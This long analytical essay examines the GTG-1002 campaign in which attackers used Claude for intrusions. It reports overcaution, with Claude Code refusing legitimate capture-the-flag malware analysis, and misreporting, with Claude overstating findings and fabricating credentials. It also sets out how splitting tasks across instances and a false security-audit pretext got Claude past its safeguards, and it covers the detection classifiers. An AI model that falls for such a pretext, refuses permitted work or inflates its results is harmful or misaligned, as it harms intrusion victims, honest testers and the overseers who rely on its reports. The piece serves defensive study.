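odds after the tasks = odds before × ratio for task 1 × ratio for task 2 × … × ratio for the last task

The ratio for a task is the share of attackers who ask for it divided by the share of honest testers who ask for it. Here every ratio is 2, so one task raises the odds that the requester is an attacker from 1:999 to 2:999, a chance of about 0.2 per cent. Ten tasks double the odds ten times, to 1,024:999, a chance of about 51 per cent.

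If a framework gives the same ten tasks to five instances, two to each, every instance multiplies the odds by 4 and arrives at a chance of about 0.4 per cent. Each estimate follows correctly from what that instance saw, and none gives much reason for alarm.

The pretext lowers the model's initial suspicion. A model that wrongly finds the claim reassuring starts at about 0.01 per cent, as in the earlier example, and reaches only about 9 per cent even if it sees all ten tasks.

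| Tasks one instance sees | Chance of an attacker, claim ignored | Chance of an attacker, claim wrongly believed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Two | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Ten | 51% | 9% |

Believing the claim divides the odds by ten, which cancels the evidence from a little over three tasks. The estimate passes 50 per cent at the tenth task for an instance that ignores the claim, and at the fourteenth for one that believes it. Splitting has the larger effect in this example, lowering each instance's estimate from 51 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Together, the two methods lower it to 0.04 per cent, which is less than the estimate for a requester the instance has no information about.

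The difference should change what a model agrees to do. At the original 0.1 per cent, the limit on acceptable damage from one attacker was 999 times the benefit to one honest tester. That limit should fall to about 250 times for an instance that has seen two tasks and ignores the claim. An instance that has seen all ten should help only if the damage is slightly smaller than the benefit, so it would refuse almost any intrusive work. But an instance that has seen two tasks and believes the claim would accept damage of up to about 2,500 times the benefit.

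Splitting the tasks does not destroy the evidence. Anyone who can see all five instances can multiply their ratios, 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, to recover the 1,024. Averaging the five estimates would not work, because the average of five 0.4 per cent chances is still 0.4 per cent. The starting odds must also be counted only once, because all five instances work for the same requester. A directing instance might be able to combine the evidence, and so might a company monitoring activity across accounts, if it can tell that the accounts belong together.

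The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent within each group, so that asking for one task makes an attacker, or an honest tester, neither more nor less likely to ask for another. Real security work is seldom like this, because testers and intruders who scan a system usually go on to examine the weaknesses that the scan found. In the extreme case, everyone who asks for the first task also asks for the other nine. The later tasks then add no evidence, and all ten together raise the chance to only 0.2 per cent.

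The error can also go in the other direction. Suppose half of all attackers ask for both of two tasks and the other half ask for neither. Among honest testers, 5 per cent ask for both, 45 per cent for only the first, 45 per cent for only the second, and 5 per cent for neither. Half of each group asks for each task, so an instance that sees only one request can't use it to distinguish attackers from testers. But attackers ask for both tasks ten times as often as honest testers do, so an instance that sees both requests should raise its estimate that the requester is an attacker from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent.

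This case is closer to Graham's description of parts that seem benign separately but together "form a pattern of malicious behavior" than to the ten independent tasks. Which of the two errors was larger in the GTG-1002 campaign depends on how much evidence of malice the tasks gave in combination. Within one target, the usual sequence of a penetration test would add little, because honest testers follow it too. The combination across targets could be much stronger evidence, because a testing firm might have any one of the victims as a client, but few firms would be testing some 30 organisations in such different fields and countries at the same time. An instance that dealt with only one target could not see that pattern, however many tasks it received.

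## What Claude was told and what it could have inferred

How much an instance could infer about the campaign depended on its instructions, the records that the framework or another instance passed to it, and whatever it came across while it worked. Nobody has published a prompt or a transcript from the campaign, so outsiders have only descriptions, nearly all from Anthropic and its employees. Any sample prompt in a secondary account is therefore invented. For example, the online magazine Futurism used a heading phrased as an order to Claude. The heading is not presented as a quotation, and its wording does not appear in Anthropic's report, Anthropic's post or Graham's testimony.

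### What the operators told Claude

The operators described the work as defensive testing, but Anthropic's documents do not specify whether the operators also claimed to have the targets' consent. *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that the operators told Claude they were carrying out security audits on behalf of the targets.

An audit of that kind implies the owner's permission, which a job title alone does not. But the sentence is the newspaper's paraphrase. In the quotation that follows, Klein said only that the hackers were pretending to work for legitimate security-testing organisations. The part about the targets may also have come from him, or the newspaper may have assumed it because security firms normally work for the owners of the systems they test.

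The operator also told Claude which organisations to examine. Graham wrote in his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security that an operator entered a target, but in his spoken remarks he said that an operator gave Claude "targets". The difference would matter if one instance received a long list, because the mix of targets was evidence against the pretext. Each campaign had a separate context, which makes a long list less likely, and Graham may have used the plural because he was condensing a long document into five minutes.

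The instructions probably became more revealing as an intrusion went on. Graham wrote that the attackers directed Claude to query databases, pick out proprietary information and sort the findings by intelligence value. If the attackers used similar words, they revealed a purpose that a security firm's client would be unlikely to have. But "intelligence value" may be Anthropic's own label for a more neutral instruction.

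The operators also replied when Claude stopped for approval. Klein gave The Wall Street Journal examples of these replies, but they seem to be illustrations rather than log extracts. Even a brief go-ahead may have made the pretext more believable, since the head of a real testing team would also sign off before anyone exploited a weakness. However, no account mentions anyone from a target organisation taking part.

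### What they left out

Anthropic wrote in its full report that Claude carried out parts of the attacks "without access to the broader malicious context", and in its post that Claude did so without "being provided the full context of their malicious purpose". The claim in the post is weaker, because an instance can find out things that nobody provided and may have some of the context without having all of it. Anthropic can check the weaker claim against its logs, which should contain the text that the operators sent. Whether an instance could have inferred the purpose from everything else in its context is a matter of judgement.

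The operators presumably did not tell Claude whom they worked for or what they planned to do with the data. An instance working on a break-in would also have had no sign that other teams might later take over the access, unless somebody mentioned it.

None of the accounts mentions a forged contract or a list of systems approved for testing. If the operators supplied neither, a careful instance of Claude could have noticed. The missing documents would have been weak evidence of deception at first, because honest testers also ask for help without sharing them. The evidence would have become stronger as the work moved from scanning a named system to entering systems that nobody had named.

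### What the work itself showed

The second column of the table follows Anthropic's full report. The other two are inferences from it.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the work showed about its purpose | Fit with a defensive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a target | Very little, beyond receiving the target and, in some cases, the pretext | Who the target was | Good, if the owner had agreed |
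| 2. Reconnaissance | Catalogued systems and looked for weaknesses; mapped the inside of at least one network | Interest in getting in, but not the reason for it | Good |
| 3. Finding and testing weaknesses | Wrote exploit code, confirmed that it worked and, after approval, gained a foothold | The aim went beyond finding a flaw | Good up to the written findings; after that, it depends on the agreed limits |
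| 4. Credentials and movement | Collected credentials and used them to reach other systems | The operators wanted wide access | Possible, if the owner allowed it |
| 5. Collecting data | Extracted account details, created a hidden account, downloaded complete results and sorted them by intelligence value | Interest in the data itself and in coming back | Poor |
| 6. Documentation and handover | Recorded services, credentials, data and progress | Little, because testers and intruders both keep records | Good for the records, but not for handing access to other teams |

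The early phases reveal little because honest and criminal work can be identical up to that point, even when the same person does both. Anthropic's September 2026 report described a member of a data-theft and extortion group who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the person had also broken into and extorted. Finding a flaw could earn a legitimate reward, and the crime lay in how the person used the access.

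The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a common baseline written by security practitioners, provides a check on the table's last column. It calls for testers and clients to agree in advance on which systems a test will include, and for testers to confirm that the client owns those systems or get permission from whoever does. Anthropic described Claude's movement between systems in the fourth phase as "self-directed targeting based on discovered infrastructure". A tester may also move from one system to the next, but only within the agreed limits. An instance that had received no limits could therefore have noticed a problem before it reached any database.

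The standard lets testers search a system they have entered for valuable information, since an owner often wants to know what an intruder could reach. Testers must protect whatever they collect, keep readable passwords out of the final report and destroy the data once the client has accepted that report. Claude's notes on harvested credentials would not be improper in themselves, because testers need working notes too. GTG-1002 differed in keeping the notes and data for further operations, but a Claude instance might not have been able to see that.

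A hidden account is one of the most obvious signs of malice, but it looks less damning when it is created than in hindsight. The standard lists creating extra accounts as a way for testers to keep access during a test, provided that they remove the accounts afterwards. Anthropic did not mention any clean-up when it described the campaign, but an instance that had just created the account could only check whether its instructions provided for removing it.

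The complete download and the sorting are harder to explain as testing. A tester can usually prove access with a few records, and copying everything exposes the client to more risk without making the finding more convincing. In Anthropic's timed example, Claude examined the data for intelligence value and then classified it by "sensitivity and utility". A client deciding what to protect first would want to know which data was sensitive, but the data's usefulness matters mainly to someone who does not already have it.

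The best innocent explanation for the fifth phase is a red-team exercise, in which testers imitate a real intruder's whole operation to see whether the defenders notice. Such an exercise can include keeping access and extracting data, but it needs especially clear rules about both, and the published versions of the pretext mention only defensive testing or audits.

In the timed example, Claude created the account, downloaded the complete results to a "local system" and ranked them before an operator reviewed anything. Anthropic did not say whether that system belonged to the victim or the operators. MITRE ATT&CK classifies this step as gathering data in one place before removing it, which would mean the data had not yet left. But Anthropic also wrote that the operators' final decisions covered what to keep as well as how much to take. If the system was the operators', Claude had already removed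 the data, and the instance that did so had unusually clear evidence of what it was doing.

### The conflict over Claude's context

Anthropic wrote in its report that Claude lacked the broader malicious context, but also that Claude kept operational context over several days and documented the complete progression of the attack. These statements are hard to reconcile if one instance did all of this, because the full history of an intrusion contains much of the evidence that it was an intrusion.

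Part of the conflict may come from using the name "Claude" for different things. A sub-agent checking a password might have almost no context, while all the instances together, with the files they wrote, would have the history of the whole operation. Both statements could then be accurate, but neither would show how much context the best-informed instance had.

The word "malicious" can be read another way. A file can record every system entered and every credential collected without recording why anyone wanted them. If the operators had presented the work as a test, the notes might have described an "assessment" throughout, and an instance of Claude reading them would have found a record consistent with that pretext. Anthropic called the notes documentation of an attack, but it has not published the headings or wording Claude used.

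The two documents also differ on when Claude took notes. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced documentation throughout all the phases, so each instance could have added its own part without reading the rest. In the post, Anthropic wrote that the attackers had Claude produce comprehensive documentation "in a final phase", and an instance compiling that record would have needed to read what earlier instances had done. The post's version may be a simplification, since the full report also numbers documentation as the sixth and last phase.

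In Anthropic's timed examples, the operator reviewed Claude's "findings and recommendations" at both approval points. An instance recommending whether to exploit a weakness needed to know what Claude had found and what access the weakness would give. One advising on which stolen data to take would also need some idea of what the operators wanted. Neither would have needed to know about the other victims. It therefore seems most likely that many sub-agents saw very little, while some instances saw most of a phase and possibly more.

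### If no instance saw enough

Claude may have complied because no instance had enough information to recognise an intrusion. Alternatively, an instance may have had enough information but accepted the pretext as the reason for the work, or failed to consider what the information meant. The explanation may differ between instances, such as a sub-agent scanning a network and an instance ranking stolen records.

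The work was split into small tasks across separate contexts and many accounts, which supports the explanation that no instance saw enough to infer its purpose. That explanation is probably correct for most of the scanning. Even an instance that saw every scan of one target would have learned little about who had ordered them or why.

Data collection is much harder to explain this way. Anthropic's example of an extraction has nine steps that depend on one another, because Claude could not rank data before collecting it. This does not prove that one instance did everything, since an instance can pass its results to the next in a file. But splitting the work would not have hidden much from the instance doing the ranking, which had the instruction and at least some of the data. Anthropic also observed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that the instances read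 a great deal of stolen material.

The contexts from the fifth phase would settle the question, because they would show whether the same instance created the account, downloaded the results and sorted them, and which earlier files each new instance loaded. Anthropic could publish much of this without revealing any prompts by reporting, for each extraction, how many instances took part and the largest number of the nine steps that appeared in any one instance's context.

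### If the pretext explained the evidence away

Anthropic's emphasis on role-play is the strongest support for the explanation that the pretext outweighed the evidence against it. Details reported elsewhere would have made the pretext more believable. An audit for the target would have given Claude a reason to enter its systems, the approval points would have resembled supervision, and the tools were ones that real testers use.

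In the invented figures used earlier, the odds that a requester was an attacker were 1 to 999, but a model wrongly reassured by the claim to be a tester would put them at 1 to 9,990. Suppose that 30 per cent of attackers ask for a hidden account, a complete download and a ranking by intelligence value, but only one honest tester in 1,000 asks for all three. An instance that sees this combination should multiply its odds by 300. The chance that the requester is an attacker is then about 23 per cent if the instance ignores the claim and about 3 per cent if it believes it.

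Even a 3 per cent chance that the user is an attacker should be enough to stop the work. At that probability, helping makes sense only if the damage an attacker would do is less than about 33 times the benefit to an honest tester. Stealing an organisation's account records and leaving a way back in would probably do more damage than that.

Suppose instead that the instance thinks one honest tester in ten would ask for the same combination. It now multiplies its odds by only 3, and its estimate stays at about 0.03 per cent. The pretext can therefore mislead a model both by making the requester seem more trustworthy and by making unusual work seem normal for the kind of test the model believes it is doing. In this example, the second effect lowers the estimate ten times as much as the first.

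There is also evidence against this explanation. If the operators used the false claim only some of the time, as Graham's testimony implies, the instances that handled stolen data may never have received it, though notes describing the work as a test could have had the same effect. The published pretext also explains scanning and exploitation much better than it explains ranking the data by intelligence value.

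Anthropic could check the logs to see whether the pretext was in the relevant contexts and whether Claude mentioned a client or a test when it explained its actions. These explanations would not be conclusive, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its choice. A controlled replay would give better evidence. Anthropic could run the same model on the same context many times, with the pretext removed from half of the runs and simulated systems in place of the victims' networks. If Claude complied about as often without the pretext, then the pretext did not make the difference at that step.

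### If Claude did not weigh the evidence

The work Claude did gives some support to the explanation that it had enough information and did not weigh it. To sort data by intelligence value, a model has to consider what the data would be worth to someone. In its post, Anthropic listed the ability to "understand context" among the recent advances in AI models that made the attack possible. If Claude understood a victim's systems well enough to find the most valuable databases, it is hard to believe that nothing in the work could have suggested theft.

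The framework sent Claude technical requests, and each result led to another request. The published accounts don't show that the framework ever had an instance check whether the work still resembled the test the operators had described. An instance given a narrow instruction could have used its understanding to carry out the task well without questioning it.

Claude's compliance is poor evidence for this explanation, because Claude would also have complied if it had seen too little or believed the pretext. A model that weighed the evidence and reached the wrong answer would look the same from outside. Anthropic has consistently described Claude as deceived, and its account deserves some weight because only Anthropic has seen the logs. But deception is also a less embarrassing explanation for the company than a model ignoring evidence it had.

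The logs would provide useful but incomplete evidence of whether Claude considered who owned the systems, whether the owner had agreed, or why the operators wanted the data. If Claude repeatedly raised these questions and answered them by referring to the test, the pretext would be the better explanation. If it never raised them during hours of work on stolen data, inattention would become more likely, but a model may not write down everything that affects its decision.

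Anthropic could test this by taking the context from just before a revealing step, such as the complete download, and asking the same model whether the work so far was consistent with an authorised security test. Claude can help interpret such material when asked, since Anthropic used it extensively to analyse the campaign's data, but the investigators had a much wider view than any instance in the campaign and already suspected an attack. A fair experiment would give the model only the text that the original instance had. It would also ask the same question about records from genuine security tests, to check that the model wasn't simply suspicious of everything. If Claude could tell the intrusion from genuine tests when asked, but had carried on when nobody asked, it had enough information to recognise the attack and failed to use it.

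## Where Claude resisted, paused or failed

The operators had to win Claude's cooperation, people approved some of its steps, and some of the results it reported were false. Accounts of the case often present these as one set of limits on what Claude could do. In his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, for example, Graham listed invented results and requests for approval together as "critical limitations in the campaign".

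Refusals, pauses and errors protect a victim to very different degrees. A model that refuses withholds its help because of what the task is. A model that pauses for approval continues once somebody agrees, and in this campaign the attacker gave the approval. A model that makes an error is still working on the attacker's task.

### The evidence that Claude refused

The best evidence of resistance is Anthropic's statement, in both of its documents of 13 November, that the operators "had to convince Claude" to take part. This suggests that Claude refused a plain request, or would have. The operators may have expected a refusal and opened with the pretext, so that they never met one. Anthropic explained the phrase only by noting that it trains Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and did not describe an occasion on which that training stopped the group.

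Klein does not describe Claude objecting in his interviews either. None of the operators' replies that he quoted to The Wall Street Journal answers an objection, and a person might say any of them to a cooperative assistant. The work stops in only one example, where the human stops it.

Klein discussed the campaign again at a security conference in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026), he said that "once it was built, it was fairly easy", and that the human had become the supervisor. This hints that Claude rarely refused, since frequent refusals would have made the framework hard to run. But he may only have meant that running the system was easier than building it.

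VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* quotes Klein at greater length, and again he mentions no refusal. The article needs careful handling because one remark it attributes to him matches a sentence in Anthropic's post word for word, and because it cites Anthropic's report as the source of an estimate of "10-15 skilled operators" for a traditional campaign, which is not in the published report.

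Neither Anthropic nor Graham has explained why most of the attempted break-ins failed. Claude's refusals could in principle be part of the reason, but Claude may also have found no weakness in a target, the target's defences may have held, an operator may have decided not to proceed, or Anthropic may have closed the account first. Anthropic has not reported any refusal that saved one of the 26 or so organisations that escaped, although it had a strong incentive to publicise one. It may have kept quiet, though, because details of what Claude refused would help other attackers.

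Without revealing any prompts, Anthropic could report how many requests Claude declined, in which phases, and how often the same group got the work done afterwards. The last number matters most, because a refusal protects nobody if another instance then does the task.

### Why Claude stopped for approval

Graham testified that "the models still requested approval" at three points: before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, before using stolen credentials, and before the final decisions about which data to remove. The other evidence suggests that the operators designed these stops, though his testimony alone could also fit a cautious model that would not go further without permission.

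Anthropic's full report describes the same three stops, which it calls authorisation gates, and says the framework managed the move from one phase to the next. If Claude had stopped because of its own doubts, the stops would probably have varied with what it found at each target. Klein told CyberScoop that the review before penetration testing was a routine in which Claude "doesn't go to the next step yet" until a person has finished reviewing.

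The stops also came late. In the operations that Anthropic gave timings for, Claude had a working exploit before the first approval in the break-in and had downloaded the data before the first approval in the data extraction. If Claude had misgivings, it had good reason to stop much earlier.

Judging by the timings, the stops took little of the operators' time. If the shortest times in each example go together, and the longest do too, the operator spent one minute for every 24 to 30 minutes of Claude's work on the break-in, and one for every 18 to 24 on the data extraction. That is enough time to read a summary and decide whether to continue, but not to persuade a reluctant model at length. The timings don't establish who introduced the stops, because a person can answer a model's own request for permission just as quickly.

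The operators had reasons to want Claude to pause for approval. Exploiting a weakness can alert the victim, and taking the wrong data could waste an intrusion that had taken days. The approvals were probably more than a formality, since Klein's examples include an operator telling Claude not to continue.

Graham's wording can still be accurate. If the operators told Claude to end each phase by reporting its findings and requesting a decision, then Claude did request approval, as instructed. Claude may also have paused on its own initiative at other times. Evidence of this would be requests for permission in the logs at points where neither the framework nor the instructions required one.

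Later attackers appear to have required fewer human approvals. Anthropic wrote that in operations between December 2025 and August 2026, people still chose targets and reviewed what the agents took. In the Russian-linked group's operation, agents rebuilt and redeployed malware whenever a security product detected it, and the human stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. The comparison is loose because these were different groups using different software. But it fits the view that attackers decide how many approvals to require based on how much they trust their system, and can remove one whenever they like.

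### False and exaggerated results

Anthropic's accounts agree that Claude sometimes made false claims, but they differ on how often, and nobody has published a rate. In its post, Anthropic wrote that Claude "occasionally" invented credentials or claimed to have extracted secret information that was in fact public. In the full report, it wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Graham told Congress that the models "frequently hallucinated", and gave false credentials and false claims of success as examples. Because he grouped exaggeration with invention, his account makes invention sound more common than the full report does.

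Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. An invented password fails the first time anyone tries it, and the framework already had Claude test credentials across each network. A false claim to have entered a system is exposed at the next step, when Claude has to do something there. Public information presented as secret is harder to detect because a person has to know, or look up, what is already public, so it could pass every automated check and reach whoever was going to use the intelligence.

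Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would exaggerate its access, "and that's what required the human review". If so, some approval points also served as quality control, which helps explain why accounts confuse the errors with the pauses. An operator who questioned a result was checking a tool's output, as an honest user would.

The amount of checking that Claude's results received is uncertain. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that the group had to validate all claimed results carefully, but in its timed examples an operator reviewed hours of work in at most twenty minutes. Anthropic may have chosen examples that went smoothly, or the operators may have done much of their checking outside the time Anthropic counted. Claude and the framework may also have done some of the checking. In the break-in example, Claude confirmed the exploit through a signal sent back from the target,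 which is better evidence than Claude's own claim that it worked.

Having to check Claude's results for errors mainly limited how many intrusions one person could supervise. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour job can, in theory, keep 24 jobs running. If false results raised the review time to an hour (an invented figure), the same operator could keep only four running. Once the operator had sorted the true results from the false ones, however, the attack on any particular victim could go ahead.

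This is why Anthropic could reasonably call the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although they were not a safeguard. A safeguard should become stricter as a task becomes more dangerous, and nothing published suggests that Claude made more mistakes when the work was more harmful. Honest testers who use Claude also have to check its results. Attackers can reduce this work by adding automated checks or waiting for a more reliable model. In one criminal operation described in the September 2026 report, AI agents did nearly all of the work of breaching a software provider and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

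The errors do not look like disguised resistance either. Every published example overstates what Claude had achieved, whereas a model trying to obstruct its users would more plausibly understate it, for instance by reporting that a target had no weaknesses. Claude may well have missed real weaknesses, and some organisations may have avoided a breach as a result. Neither the operators nor Anthropic's investigators would easily have noticed such omissions, so the published examples probably give a one-sided picture of Claude's reliability.

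### Anthropic's tests of malicious requests

No public source gives the share of GTG-1002's requests that Claude refused, but Anthropic tests how often its models refuse malicious requests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document for a model released shortly after Anthropic detected the campaign, includes a test called "Malicious use of Claude Code". Anthropic used a test of the same name for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

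An unofficial summary of the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the test's design and results. Anthropic had not fully released this model when Klein spoke in April 2026. According to the summary's page on *Claude Code*, the test gives a model malicious, benign and dual-use tasks (those that can serve either honest or harmful ends) in a Claude Code environment. Anthropic records how often the model refuses the malicious tasks and how often it succeeds at the others.

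According to *Section 8* of the summary, Mythos Preview refused 96.72 per cent of the malicious requests, Opus 4.6 refused 83.31 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94 per cent. About one in thirty requests therefore got past Mythos Preview, one in six got past Opus 4.6 and one in five got past Sonnet 4.6. The older models failed on newly added tasks that involved creating ransomware, so a model's score depends partly on which tasks Anthropic includes, and rates from different system cards may not be comparable.

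The improvement came with a lower success rate on dual-use and benign tasks, 92.75 per cent for Mythos Preview against 97.47 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a million people ask for help and 1,000 of them are attackers. At these rates, Mythos Preview would refuse about 158 more attackers than Sonnet 4.6, but it would also fail about 47,000 more honest people, or roughly 300 for each extra attacker refused. The real number of honest people failed is probably lower, because everyday requests are easier than test tasks and some of the failures may not be refusals, but a small fall in success on legitimate tasks can still affect far more people than a large rise in refusals of attackers.

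The summary mentions neither false claims of authorisation nor jobs divided among several instances, so these refusal rates cannot predict how Claude would respond to GTG-1002's methods. The score on dual-use tasks may be more relevant. A vulnerability scan or credential check can look like dual-use work in isolation, and Anthropic counts completing such work as a success. This is the right way to score help for honest users, but a model that completed every task given to GTG-1002's sub-agents could also score well. A high refusal rate for openly malicious requests mainly shows that attackers need to hide their purpose, as this group did.

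Later evidence is encouraging but hard to interpret. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. All the cyber operations described in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Stronger refusals may have contributed, but Anthropic also puts extra safeguards around those models, and attackers may have had less access to them, so the absence of cases does not show which measure worked.

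A model that is good at refusing malicious requests can still fail to recognise harm in the middle of a task. Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet. In the case that concerned the company most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. The parallel with GTG-1002 is only partial, because the investigation concerned how the models pursued their tasks rather than users who lied to them. But the finding makes it more plausible that an instance that had accepted the pretext would explain away later signs of a real intrusion.

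Refusals can also weaken when a model acts on a computer instead of answering in a chat. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests of computer use. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, and concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when a model works through a graphical interface. GTG-1002 worked largely through commands and connected tools, so the finding may apply only partly to its campaign. Mythos Preview refused 93.75 per cent of malicious computer-use requests, but its improvement over earlier models was within the margin of error, according to the summary.

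### Refusals of legitimate security work

While GTG-1002 was using Claude for real intrusions, honest users could find it too cautious. The clearest published example comes from a capture-the-flag competition, in which teams solve security puzzles and submit hidden text, called a flag, to prove each solution. Dragos, an industrial security company, ran the competition for 48 hours at the end of October 2025 with more than 1,000 teams.

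In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that their own agent, CAI, solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished sixth. They also tried Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 on various challenges in a similar setup, and reported "systematic refusals" when they asked it to analyse malware, work out what compiled programs do and classify threats, even though they had told it the work was for a competition or for education. In the one case they illustrate, Claude Code stopped before running any tool, while CAI opened the file and continued.

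The comparison is weak evidence of how often this happens. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, so they benefit if a rival product looks unusable. They don't report how many challenges were attempted or refused, so "systematic" could mean a handful of cases. They say CAI's safety model considers context, but they call its workflow "unrestricted" in an illustration caption. If CAI has few restrictions, its compliance doesn't show that it understood the context better.

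Still, the refusals are plausible, since Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can block permitted security work. Claude Code refused tasks for people who truthfully said they were taking part in an exercise, yet it helped the espionage group, GTG-1002, which falsely claimed to be running tests. A difference in models may partly explain this, as Anthropic has not said which ones GTG-1002 used. The espionage group had also invested heavily in making Claude useful, while researchers comparing two products had little reason to keep trying after a refusal.

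The material itself may also have affected whether Claude refused. Malware looks dangerous even when a defender is examining it, while an intruder's network scan can look routine. If Claude reacted mainly to how dangerous the material looked, its refusals would most affect people who study attacks and do much less to stop an intruder using ordinary tools. Anthropic could test this by giving Claude the same defensive exercise with and without real malware, and comparing both refusal rates with the rate for an intrusion that uses only standard tools.

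## How Anthropic detected the campaign and what it changed

Anthropic ended the GTG-1002 campaign by closing the operators' accounts after one of its automated systems flagged activity that Claude had helped carry out. As far as anyone has disclosed, Claude's refusals, pauses and errors had not stopped the campaign.

### From the alert to the closed accounts

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security in writing that Anthropic runs several systems to detect suspicious activity, and he gave cyber classifiers and YARA rules as examples. A cyber classifier is a program that estimates, from the text going into and out of the model, whether someone is using it for hacking. A YARA rule is a pattern, such as a string of characters from known malware, that a scanner searches for. One of Anthropic's systems triggered an immediate human investigation. Graham did not say which one, and Anthropic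 may have systems he did not mention.

A YARA rule matches only patterns that someone has already described. Such rules work well against malware that attackers reuse, but GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source tools, and a rule that matched those would also flag legitimate security testing. A classifier can detect activity that nobody described in advance, though it usually makes more mistakes. A classifier therefore seems more likely to have raised the alert, but this is a guess.

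Anthropic wrote in its full report that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This could have happened in two ways. The system may have added up suspicious signs over time and raised an alert when the total passed a limit. Or it may have judged each exchange separately and missed nearly all of them before catching one, since a long campaign gives even a weak detector many chances. Anthropic's phrase fits both explanations, but they would call for different fixes. The first kind of system would need a lower limit or better signs, while the second would need to combine signs across exchanges.

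Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Closing each account right away stops part of the attack but also warns the operators, who may abandon accounts that investigators have not yet found. Anthropic has not explained how it weighed these effects.

At the December hearing, Representative Morgan Luttrell asked Graham whether a human or software had found the attack. Graham said both had, since automated measures triggered the human investigation. Luttrell then asked what would happen as AI replaced people in carrying out attacks, given that Anthropic had needed people to find this one. Graham replied that he was enormously optimistic about using AI to find attacks. Hansen, the Google witness, said his company had used earlier forms of AI behind Gmail, its app store and its Chrome browser for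 almost a decade with no humans involved. That record is less reassuring here because wrongly blocking an email does little damage, whereas an automated ban could cut off a security firm in the middle of a client's test.

### The two-week delay

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity", according to Graham's statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The attacks may have begun earlier than Anthropic could confirm. The investigation then took ten days, so the last account may have stayed open for up to 24 days after the first confirmed attack.

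In Anthropic's two timed examples, the break-in and the data extraction together took Claude three to ten hours. Two weeks is long enough for 33 to 112 such sequences back to back, and the operators worked on several targets at once. The real number was far smaller, because most attempts failed, the operators worked office hours, and the examples omit the credential work between the two stages. Still, an alert that takes days can limit a campaign but come too late to protect its first victims.

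Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken so long and how Anthropic would find similar attacks faster. Graham pointed out that the company had detected and disrupted this one, and cited the attackers' use of a private network, their splitting of the work into subtasks, and their deception of Claude.

The network and the task splitting explain a slow alert quite well. Hiding the source of the traffic makes it harder to notice that many accounts belong to one group, and small, ordinary tasks give a classifier as little to react to as they give Claude. The deception mainly explains why Claude helped, but it could also have slowed detection if Anthropic treats a run of refusals as a warning sign, or if a classifier that read the same conversation also read the false story. Graham did not get to the question about faster detection.

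### What Anthropic could see and Claude could not

An instance of Claude has access only to its own context, so it cannot count the requests the user's account has sent that day or tell that another instance is breaking into a different company for the same people. Anthropic can do both, at least in principle.

Anthropic treated the request rate, and the gap between the amount of data going in and the amount of text coming out, as signs of autonomy, but did not say that either raised the alert. Both would be weak evidence of malice, because an honest firm using agents to test a client's network could produce the same figures. The operation's length and range of targets are stronger evidence, but a company can see them only after linking the accounts.

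Anthropic described some of these links in its September 2026 report. It found the same commercial VPN exit point in two of three related Chinese surveillance cases, and traced logins for an account used in virus research to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. GTG-1002's private network would have hidden much of this kind of evidence.

Accounts also don't reliably identify who is using Claude. The virus-research account turned out to belong to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that added up everything on that account would have mixed innocent and suspicious work. When attackers use stolen credentials, their requests appear under a legitimate customer's name. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely with stolen credentials.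 Some customers also use services that keep no record of their requests, which protects confidential work but leaves investigators little evidence to connect.

### Magaziner's instant flag

Magaziner responded to Graham's account of the deception by proposing that requests to find vulnerabilities be flagged instantly. He then used his remaining time to ask all the witnesses what regulation was needed. Hansen answered by describing Google's voluntary security framework, and no witness responded to the flagging proposal.

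The other testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security shows that the idea would hinder defensive work. Graham's written statement promoted an Anthropic tool that checks a codebase for vulnerabilities with a single command and can suggest repairs before the code goes into use. Every use of that tool is a request to find vulnerabilities, so a literal version of Magaziner's rule would flag all its users. Hansen described Google's CodeMender project, which uses AI to help defenders patch vulnerabilities.

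The flag could be limited to live systems, leaving out code that the user already has. This would spare most developers, and it would have covered most of what GTG-1002 did. But it would miss work like that Anthropic found in the GTG-10007 case, where the group had Claude study the software of security products and network equipment, then tested its exploits on copies in its own laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. In another, the group tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at government organisations. Magaziner's suspicion therefore has some basis even when there is no apparent victim, although honest researchers also study products in laboratories.

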